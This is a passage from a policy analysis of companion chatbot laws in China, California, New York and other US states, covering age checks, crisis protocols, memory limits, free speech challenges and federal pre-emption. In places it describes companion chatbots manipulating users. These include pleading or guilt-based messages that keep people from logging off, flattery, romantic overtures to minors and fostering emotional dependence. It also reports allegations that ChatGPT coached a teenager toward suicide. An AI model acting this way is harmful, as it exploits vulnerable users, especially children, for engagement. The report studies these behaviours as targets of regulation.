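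The question may make little practical difference, because a companion is also a generative AI service and so falls under the 2023 rules anyway. Those rules require the national regulator to have other bodies take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese law, which in practice means blocking them. Officials can also put pressure on app stores and payment companies.

These tools all keep the service out, but none of them makes a foreign provider add a crisis protocol or a minor mode. A teenager in Chengdu who gets past the block with a VPN receives whatever protection the provider offers elsewhere, which may be none. It is also doubtful that a company "offers" its service to the Chinese public merely by failing to notice VPN users.

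### Does strictness at home export risk?

Critics of strict rules could cite MiniMax as proof that such rules only move the danger. They could argue that China removed Glow, so MiniMax took the looser product abroad and left foreigners with the risk. KrASIA partly supports this, reporting that Talkie turned to foreign markets with less strict regulation to keep up its momentum.

The 2026 Measures can't have prompted MiniMax to launch Talkie abroad, because the app was already three years old when they took effect. Older rules on obscenity and licensing could have. But KrASIA describes Glow as a trial run for Talkie, and MiniMax launched Talkie only three months after Glow was removed. MiniMax probably had some plan for a foreign version before the removal.

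Competition is another explanation. In The Star's *Chinese AI social media apps see demand rise in overseas markets* (2024), MiniMax's co-founder Yan Junjie said that competition is freer in many foreign markets than on the mainland, where large technology companies dominate. Yan had a reason to prefer this explanation to one about pornography. Still, Tencent, itself a large company, made a similar move when its music business closed its Weiban chatbot on the mainland in June 2024 to concentrate on other countries.

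MiniMax's accounts offer a better test, because companion rules shouldn't affect where it sells its other products, such as video generators and coding models. In 2025, 73% of its revenue came from outside the mainland. Its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, brought in 35% of revenue in the first nine months. Assuming that share held all year, at least 38 of the other 65 percentage points came from abroad, even if all the companion revenue did too. So MiniMax earned more than half of its other revenue abroad, and would probably have taken its companion there under any rules.

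Willingness to pay is harder to separate from regulation, because strict content rules may be part of the reason the home market looks poor. Alien Chat's subscribers paid an average of about 150 yuan ($22) in less than a year, despite the usual argument that Chinese consumers won't pay for apps. Talkie and Xingye's paying users spent an average of $8 in 2024. These were different products, and Alien Chat attracted a small and keen group, but the comparison suggests that some people in China will pay well for a companion that the law forbids. Content rules may also have held back Xingye, which has done worse than Talkie despite having a higher share of women, who KrASIA reports are more inclined to pay for companions.

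China's rules probably influenced what MiniMax sold abroad more than they influenced its decision to sell there. It is unclear how much danger this added for foreigners, because an American teenager without Talkie could have downloaded Character.AI or Replika instead. Pressure from the United States later led MiniMax to make Talkie stricter, so a looser foreign version can become stricter if the countries that receive it object.

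## The companion chatbot laws of California and New York

In November 2025, New York became the first American state to regulate AI companions, and California followed two months later. Both states' first laws required warnings and crisis protocols. By the end of October 2026, each state had enacted a second law that restricts how companions work, for example by limiting what they may retain about a minor. The laws apply to any company that serves users in the state, so they also cover foreign apps such as Talkie.

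| Law | Adopted | In force | Who can sue under it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's companion models law | May 2025 | 5 November 2025 | The attorney general |
| California's SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by a breach |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | 10 September 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
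| New York's S9051B | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The attorney general |

### Warnings and crisis protocols

New York's legislators put their first companion chatbot law into the 2025 state budget, as WSKG (2025) reported. It covers AI systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system apparently has to do all three, so a provider could try to avoid the law by stopping its chatbot from asking about emotions unprompted.

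*New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two main duties. At the start of each session and at least every three hours, the provider must tell users that the companion is a computer program that can't feel human emotions. It must also detect signs of suicide or self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service. Both duties apply to adults and minors. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, and the money goes to suicide prevention.

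California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The law, as published in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts simple voice assistants, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and bots used only for tasks such as customer service. ChatGPT plainly has the capabilities in the definition, so the law probably covers it.

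For every user, the provider must:

- disclose that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human
- maintain a crisis protocol and publish its details
- warn that companions may not be suitable for some minors

If the provider knows that the user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human
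- take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and direct suggestions that the minor engage in sexual conduct

These duties leave a lot out. A 14-year-old who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night never sees a reminder. Written erotic roleplay isn't clearly covered if the chatbot produces no images and doesn't tell the minor to do anything. Because the duties depend on what the provider knows, companies also have a reason not to ask users their age.

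From 1 July 2027, providers must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their protocols. The office will publish the data, which should give the public its first official count of these referrals but can't show whether users contacted those services.

SB 243 also lets injured people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum helps families who might struggle to put a dollar figure on the harm. OpenAI praised the law. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said industry pressure had watered it down and called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*.

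### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Steyer's group had wanted a different bill. AB 1064, an Assembly bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred providers from offering a companion to minors unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) lists what the bill targeted:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
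- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law
- sexual interactions
- validating a child's beliefs or desires at the expense of accuracy or safety
- pursuing engagement in ways that override these safeguards

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that teenagers need to learn how to use AI safely, and that keeping it from them wouldn't prepare them for a world where AI is common. He promised to work on another bill the following year that would build on SB 243.

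AB 1064 borrowed New York's three-part definition of a companion, which is narrower than the one in SB 243, though the industry coalition against the bill also complained that it was too broad. The difficulty was the phrase "not foreseeably capable". Nobody can guarantee what a language model will write, so a provider can always foresee that some child will get a bad reply. The coalition gave the example of a chatbot that offers weight-loss tips to someone with an undisclosed eating disorder. The tips might help most users, but for that person they could count as encouraging the disorder.

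Supporters of AB 1064 blamed lobbying. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign", and Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* concludes that the governor largely took the industry's side. He may have, but the objection to the bill was a good one. Read strictly, it required more reliability than any provider could offer, and the safe response would have been to exclude everyone under 18.

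### Adam's Law

The new bill, SB 1119, arrived within a year. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family alleges that ChatGPT coached him. Bauer-Kahan and Steve Padilla, the senator behind SB 243, were among the bill's authors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, noted that the bill had broad support, including from OpenAI. The company had lobbied to shape the bill, in talks that a participant described as occasionally heated. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part, according to Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

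SB 1119 differs from AB 1064 mainly in its standard of care. Its text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful outputs, so one harmful reply doesn't automatically put a provider in breach. This probably explains why Newsom signed SB 1119 after vetoing AB 1064, even though it lists more unwanted behaviour.

**Establishing age.** A provider must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains how this will work. Under another California law, a phone or computer's operating system asks for the user's age during account setup, then sends apps a signal showing one of four age brackets. If there is no signal, as will often happen in a web browser, the provider must use methods that meet the state's rules for social media. The attorney general's draft of those rules allows face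 scans, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a user's own statement of age.

One route may be stricter than the other. An app's age signal is only as accurate as the age entered when the device was set up, so a 13-year-old with a parent's old tablet could pass as an adult in the app but not on the website.

A provider that doesn't check ages must leave the default limits on for each user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. Few adults would pay for a companion with those limits, so companies that sell companions to adults will almost certainly check ages.

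**Limits for minors.** By default, a provider that admits minors must turn off push notifications and any memory carried from one conversation to the next. It must also limit a minor to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Sixteen- and 17-year-olds can have memory by default if the provider adds safeguards against its reinforcing risky topics. (The European Commission proposed a similar default for memory a week after Newsom signed the law.)

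The provider must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in the child, or claiming a special understanding of them
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child should return often
- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
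- using excessive praise that is out of proportion to the context

If the provider concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked, offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. The provider can choose at this stage, although some press reports, including Lecher's, describe the alert to parents as compulsory. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

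**Risk assessments and audits.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a provider must assess the risk that it will cause children physical, financial or severe psychological harm, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. The provider must also describe its tests, reduce the risks it finds and publish a child safety policy. Independent audits start by January 2029 and then take place every two years.

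However, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. That probably exempts most of the companion industry until then, including the developers of Replika and Talkie, whose known revenues are well below the threshold. The earlier audits will therefore apply to companies like OpenAI and Google, and not to the apps that De Freitas and colleagues found sending pleading messages to users, though those apps still have to follow the other rules.

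**Penalties.** Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Children and parents can sue over actual harm, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum. The legislature removed two provisions from an earlier version of the bill, one letting families seek punitive damages and one imposing a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk.

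Providers that exclude minors avoid most of these requirements. Forlini reported that Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the bill, but the exemption is partial. Providers that exclude minors must still establish users' ages, not just state an age limit in their terms, and publish a description of how they do so.

SB 1119 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but most of the replacements don't begin until 1 July. On a plain reading, California will have no three-hour reminder requirement and no specific rule against sexual images in chats with minors for six months. The practical effect may be small, because the general crisis protocol remains, other laws still prohibit child sexual abuse material, and providers that have already built the reminder have little reason to remove it for half a year.

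### New York's twelve banned features

New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed bill S9051B with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, reported that the legislature passed the bill unanimously in June.

The law covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", even if the system doesn't simulate a relationship or meet anyone's social needs. Customer service bots, research tools and technical assistants are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. The law therefore seems to cover nearly every general-purpose chatbot, so users who made the easiest switch, from a companion app to ChatGPT, would still be using a covered system.

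The text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans twelve kinds of feature for minors:

1. suggesting that the chatbot, or a character it plays, is human, alive or feels human emotions
2. stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority over them
3. offering personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asks for them
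4. flattery or sycophancy
5. unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions
6. using health or other personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
7. deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature
8. any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once the attorney general has listed it in regulations
9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
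10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or a refusal to seek help
11. putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. producing, describing or facilitating sexually explicit conduct

Some of these bans are uncontroversial, but others cover a good deal of ordinary conversation. A chatbot that plays Juliet for a pupil's English homework is presenting a fictional character who feels human emotions, and one that says which of two essay openings it prefers may be giving a personal opinion. California bans praise only when it is excessive and out of proportion, but New York bans flattery without that qualification. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

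A more serious problem with New York's memory rule is that it has no exception for child safety. California's law and the EU's proposal both let a chatbot retain the information it needs to keep a child safe. Under New York's rule, a chatbot couldn't take into account suicidal thoughts a child had mentioned the night before, though the provider could still show every minor a crisis line.

The Business Council of New York State's memo on an earlier version of the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, argues that it would "effectively ban minors" from useful tools, including educational ones. That overstates the effect, because a provider can still offer minors a chatbot that answers questions in a neutral tone. But it is hard to keep a language model's answers neutral rather than friendly, and S9051B covers features that produce a banned output "at any point" in an interaction, with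 no allowance for reasonable efforts. A cautious company might decide that excluding minors is cheaper, as Newsom feared would happen under AB 1064.

### Age checks and remedies in New York

A provider may offer the banned features only to users who aren't known minors, and only after checking their age by an approved method. An adult who refuses the check gets the restricted version. The Business Council calls this contradictory, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be under 18 but also requires the provider to find out. The two parts can work together, though, because the provider must check users' ages but doesn't break the law if a child gets past a sound check.

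The approved methods for checking age are those in the state's social media rules. Until those rules take effect, S9051B sets its own standard. The method must reasonably guard against circumvention, and the provider can accept users' word about their age only if they say they are minors. The provider must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't use government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider. The provider must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it, and can't use it for anything else.

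Only the attorney general can enforce the law, though an earlier version let individuals sue for damages, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, repayment of users' money, and the company's profits from the breach. The law doesn't specify whether each message, user or feature counts as a separate violation, so the maximum penalty could be small or very large. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which could be worse than the fine for a company whose main asset is its model.

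Whether New York's law applies depends on where the user physically is. A teenager in Albany who uses a VPN to appear in New Jersey is still covered, even though the provider may not know where they are. Blocking New York's internet addresses doesn't remove all the legal risk, so some providers may prefer to check ages nationwide. Teenagers in other states would then get a safer or duller companion because of New York's law.

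### One conversation under the four laws

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot on Monday evening that they have been skipping school because of bullies. On Tuesday the chatbot brings this up, says it missed the user and asks them not to log off. The provider knows the user's age, and no parent has changed the settings.

| What the companion does | The two 2025 laws | Adam's Law, from July 2027 | S9051B, from January 2027 |
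| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remembers the confession | Lawful | Prohibited by default, but a parent can turn memory on | Prohibited, whatever the parents want |
| Says it missed the user | Lawful | Probably prohibited, as a claim to feel emotion | Prohibited, as a claim to feel emotion |
| Asks the user not to log off | Lawful | Probably prohibited, as discouraging a break | Prohibited if it is an emotional appeal |

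Under the 2025 laws the provider would only have to show the required notices and, if the confession had involved self-harm, follow its crisis protocol. In January 2027 a teenager in Buffalo will be protected from all three messages, but one in Los Angeles will not be protected until July.

New York's list is weak against some messages that try to keep users from logging off. "Please stay, I'll be lonely" is an emotional appeal, but the "one more thing" message, the most effective in De Freitas's experiment, may not count as one. New York's ban on putting engagement first might not cover it either, because the ban applies only when engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. California's rule against discouraging breaks fits this tactic better, and the one-hour limit would end the session anyway.

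If the provider has established that the user is an adult, all three messages remain lawful in both states. New York's 2025 law still requires the periodic notice that the program can't feel human emotions, but the program could tell a lonely user on the same screen that it missed them. China bans inducing emotional dependence in users of any age, but neither California nor New York has tried anything similar.

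### Enforcement and related lawsuits

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a penalty under New York's 2025 law or of a court ruling that applies SB 243. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, but they relied on general consumer protection laws. The two newer laws haven't taken effect, and the start date of New York's is in some doubt. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, although the bill's text gives 1 January.

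Nobody appears to have challenged any of the four laws in court. The technology industry has instead challenged the social media laws passed around the same time, and some of those cases could affect companions.

In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued on free speech grounds to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts personalised feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The Act's rules are due to take effect on 25 January (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules before January*, 2026), and they contain the age checks that the chatbot law, S9051B, borrows. If a judge blocks the rules, the chatbot law's own standard for age checks will continue to apply. But if the judge finds that age checks themselves violate free speech, companion providers will be able to use the same argument against the chatbot law.

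Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging a California law on addictive feeds that Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) summarises their claim that the law overrides editorial discretion and parental choice. Adam's Law may have been treated differently because OpenAI supports it, or just because its main duties are still months away.

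### The free speech objections

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, so laws that require notices can be challenged as compelled speech. NetChoice has challenged New York's mental health warnings for social media, arguing that they force companies to "speak the state's preferred message", and a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. American courts are more tolerant of notices that state plain facts, such as "You are talking to an AI". SB 243's warning that companions may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion, which makes it easier to challenge.

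The limits on what a chatbot may write are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that the games were protected speech and that the state couldn't create a new exception for children. A provider could argue the same about a chatbot's opinions or compliments, and also that New York's terms are so vague that companies would suppress harmless replies along with harmful ones.

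The states would probably answer that they regulate how a product works, not the ideas it expresses. New York's law calls the twelve items "design features". That label fits the memory rule, but a ban on "personal opinions" is hard to apply without reading what the chatbot wrote. California's time limits and notification settings fit the states' argument better. Courts also have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that it is.

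Both states also say that they are responding to serious harm. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that, at the signing, Governor Kathy Hochul described a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. This is a strong reason to ban encouragement of suicide, but a weaker reason to ban telling a teenager which novel is better. Both new laws let a court strike down one part and keep the rest, so New York could lose its ban on opinions but keep its ban on encouraging self-harm.

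Age checks restrict adults too, because some will give up a lawful service rather than prove their age. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. That decision helps the states only partly, because it concerned material that minors have no constitutional right to see, and most of what New York bans isn't sexual.

### The privacy objections

Both of the newer laws give providers a reason to check every user's age, which raises the same privacy concerns as in the EU. To address these concerns, New York requires providers to delete age-check data immediately and offer an alternative to government identification, and California's draft rules allow proofs that reveal only whether the user is a minor. These safeguards are decent as written, but users can't easily tell whether a company has deleted a face scan, and small foreign apps may be the least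 likely to delete one.

Minors also have an interest in privacy from their parents. A gay teenager might tell a companion something that would be dangerous to say at home. Adam's Law partly addresses this by requiring providers to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified. It also bars providers from alerting a parent to an imminent threat if the alert would put the child at risk of serious harm. The warning could still lead some children to say less, as could China's rule on emergency contacts.

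S9051B bans features that use sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health after 12 hours or in a later session, but companies can still store that information. Hochul said the bill would stop chatbots from keeping it, which goes further than the text. For example, if a 15-year-old told a companion about being bullied, the companion couldn't mention it in a later session, but the provider could store it for years.

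## Other US states and the limits of state power

Ten other US states have passed laws on AI companions, and all but Hawaii's take effect in 2027. Americans cross state borders freely and keep using the same apps, so a state can't easily separate its own users from other states' users.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with companion laws on 1 September 2026, including California and New York. The total still seems to be twelve in early December. New York has since passed its second law, so Rhode Island is now the only one of the twelve without extra duties towards minors.

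The total depends on what counts as a companion law. ABA Journal mentions a Texas ban on using AI to encourage self-harm and a New Hampshire law under which a chatbot's sexual solicitation of a child can be child endangerment, but neither is specifically about companions. Tennessee's Curbing Harmful AI Technology Act only orders a study, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB1700* (2026). Arizona's governor vetoed a companion bill in June, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

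### What the ten laws require

The comparison by Tobey and colleagues shows a common core with a few outliers.

| Requirement | States, apart from California and New York |
| --- | --- |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All ten |
| Maintain a crisis protocol | All ten |
| Give minors extra protection | All except Rhode Island |
| Respond more strongly to repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
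| Estimate users' ages | Colorado, and Georgia where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it |
| Keep companions away from minors if certain harms are foreseeable | Connecticut |

The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business tools and other narrow uses. Most of the other states' laws cover only humanlike chatbots that sustain a relationship over several interactions, so the provider of a general-purpose chatbot can more easily argue that it is exempt. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products fell outside them. If they succeed, a teenager could lose a law's protection by switching to an exempt app.

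Connecticut bars providers from offering a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" any of a list of harmful interactions. The wording is close to that of the California bill Newsom vetoed, and a strict court could likewise find that no companion may be offered to minors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) calls the law a potential ban on providing chatbots to children.

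A provider could argue that harm is no longer reasonably foreseeable once it has tested its safeguards thoroughly. That argument might work for encouraging suicide, but the list also includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise to an anxious 16-year-old might count as offering such a service. Connecticut is a small market, so some companies may decide that it is easier to exclude its teenagers than to determine whether their chatbots comply.

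Washington and Oregon restrict manipulative engagement with minors from 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). A version of Washington's *ESHB 2225* from before its final passage targets any technique that causes the companion to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. LexBlog gives the examples of mimicking a romantic partner and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

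An authority wouldn't have to prove that the minor became dependent or suffered harm, though it might under the EU's AI Act. But providers only have to take reasonable measures, and only if they know that the user is a minor or direct the chatbot at minors. This gives providers a reason not to ask users their age, as California's SB 243 does.

Users can sue in both Washington and Oregon. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* describes Washington's private right of action, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) puts Oregon's damages at $1,000 per violation. Judgments in these lawsuits are easier to enforce across borders than Italy's fine against Luka, because American courts must generally honour money judgments from other states. For example, a family that won in Seattle could collect from a company in San Francisco.

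### Colorado's age estimates

Under Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, providers will no longer benefit from not asking users' ages, because from 1 January 2027 they must estimate them by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. The attorney general proposed detailed rules in August (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). The final rules may differ, since the attorney general scheduled a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

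Under the August draft, a provider couldn't rely solely on users' stated ages, or make a government document the only way to prove age. It would have to use age signals from the device or app store, but couldn't wilfully ignore evidence that contradicted them. It also couldn't treat someone as an adult because an age check was inconclusive.

The provider would also have to revise its age estimate as new evidence appeared, including evidence from conversations. The draft's examples are repeated talk of high school and consistently playing the child in parent-child roleplay. This could identify a 14-year-old on a parent's old tablet, whom a device signal would miss. But it raises the same privacy problem as behavioural age checks in the EU, and it may mistake a teacher who talks about school, or an adult who likes that kind of roleplay, for a minor.

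The draft rejects the much looser standard that the technology industry had requested. NetChoice's *Comments for the Record on Colorado’s Pre-Rulemaking Considerations* (2026) argued that a user's own statement should be enough unless the provider wilfully disregarded contrary information, because stronger checks require more sensitive data about minors.

NetChoice did better on emotional dependence. It wanted the rules to target specific conduct, such as claiming exclusivity or penalising a user for leaving, rather than ordinary warmth and memory. To decide whether a provider took reasonable measures, the draft would have officials consider whether it tested its safeguards against:

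- claiming a romantic relationship between an adult and a minor
- encouraging secrecy or withdrawal from trusted adults
- implying that the chatbot is uniquely able to understand the child
- using loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the child talking

The last item describes many of the farewell messages that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. The draft would also turn memory off by default for minors. The minor could apparently turn it on, whereas in California only a parent can.

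### Which state's law applies to a user

Companion laws apply based on the user's connection to a state rather than the company's, but they don't all define that connection the same way. According to Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* (2025), New York's first law covers companions available to the state's residents, and California's covers those available in the state.

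A 16-year-old from Buffalo might spend July with cousins in Ohio, which has no companion law. If New York's first law applies to residents wherever they are, she should still see its reminders on her phone. New York's newer law, S9051B, depends on physical location, so the twelve features it bans could become available to her again in Ohio. S9051B would also protect her Ohio cousin during a weekend in Buffalo.

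A provider can infer a user's location from an internet address, a billing address, a phone number or the device's location service, but these may point to different states. Using a VPN shouldn't change which law applies, though the provider could argue that it couldn't have known where the user was. That defence would be weaker if a user who appeared to be in Nevada had given a Seattle billing address.

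Location checks can be wrong even when people don't use a VPN. When the social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi in August 2025 over the state's law on age checks, it also cut off some people elsewhere whose mobile networks routed their traffic through Mississippi.

### Will companies comply state by state?

There seems to be no public example of a companion provider responding to a state's law by withdrawing from that state, varying its features by state, or announcing that it would apply that state's rule nationwide. This isn't surprising, because most of the laws aren't yet in force.

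The cost of each duty gives some idea of whether providers will apply it nationwide. MultiState reports that Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors, while the other states with set intervals allow three hours. (Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also lists Georgia as hourly.) A provider could satisfy all these intervals by reminding every user hourly, which would cost almost nothing. Crisis protocols will probably also spread nationwide, because a company would struggle to explain why it referred a suicidal user to help in Oregon but not in Nevada.

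Limits on memory and romance remove features people pay for, so companies have more reason to confine those limits to minors or to particular states. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that comply with California's SB 243 not to assume that they also comply in Washington and Oregon.

A provider may not be able to apply every state's strictest rule everywhere. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require a stronger response to repeated signs of crisis, and Colorado's draft counts signs that recur throughout a user's interactions with the service. New York bans features that use a minor's health information from an earlier session. If a chatbot remembered on Wednesday that a child had sent a suicidal message on Monday, that might help its provider comply with Colorado's rule but break New York's. The provider would need two versions of the chatbot, or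 a separate safety system that can recognise a recurring crisis without the chatbot using what the child said before.

### Interstate commerce and the pork case

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or unduly burden interstate trade, even where Congress hasn't acted. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause. A companion provider could invoke it by arguing that one state's law in effect forces it to redesign its product for the whole country.

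*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision, makes that argument harder to make. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states, and producers said the law would force costly changes on farms across the country. They asked the Court to treat as invalid almost any law that in practice controlled business outside the state, and did not claim that this one favoured Californian farmers.

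All nine justices refused to adopt that rule, and the court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four. The justices disagreed about an older test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Some thought judges should not weigh pig welfare against farmers' costs. But a majority kept the test, and the four dissenters would have let the producers try to prove that the law failed it.

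Companion laws look fairly safe under this decision. They treat companies from every state alike, their purpose is to protect local children, and software is probably easier to adapt for one state than a pork supply chain. If a provider gives everyone the Washington version because that is cheaper, a court may well see that as a business choice.

The provider has a stronger case when it can't confine a law's effects to the state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on indecent online material because publishers couldn't keep their material out of New York, so the law in effect regulated the whole internet. The comparison is weaker now because location tools have improved a lot, though they still aren't perfect, as VPNs and Bluesky's mistake show. A law that expressly controlled what a Washington company told a user in Texas would be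 much more vulnerable than any of these twelve laws.

### What Congress and the president could override

Congress can solve the problem by pre-empting state laws, which means displacing them with federal law, but this could also remove the protections those laws provide. The president can't pre-empt state laws alone. President Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and called for a national framework. According to a presentation by the law firm FKKS (2026), the order doesn't itself override state laws and wouldn't pre-empt "kids safety laws", and there had been no movement from the task force as of about May. The exception for child safety might not protect duties towards adults, such as Colorado's requirement for notices every three hours.

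Several federal proposals would regulate chatbots, but none had become law by early December 2026:

- **The GUARD Act.** As introduced in October 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, it would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks for all chatbot users.
- **The House's child safety package.** PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the House approved it overwhelmingly on 29 June. IAPP's *A view from DC* had earlier listed the House's KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the EU proposal, among the federal bills with chatbot restrictions.
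- **Four Senate committee bills.** Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that they address addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".
- **The SAFE KIDS Act.** Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a federal framework for chatbot safety, privacy and parental control in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).
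- **The Kim and Husted bill.** News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported in July that it would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children.

Other proposals threaten state laws more. A bipartisan House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported in June. Most companion laws govern how a finished product interacts with its users, so they might survive. California's requirement to assess a chatbot's risks before release is closer to regulating development, so it is easier to challenge.

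The same month, the White House offered Congress a trade that paired blocking state AI laws with passing online safety measures for children, including federal age verification (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). A Senate draft reported in September would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The effect on companions would depend heavily on whether the final text exempted child safety laws.

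### One national rule or fifty experiments

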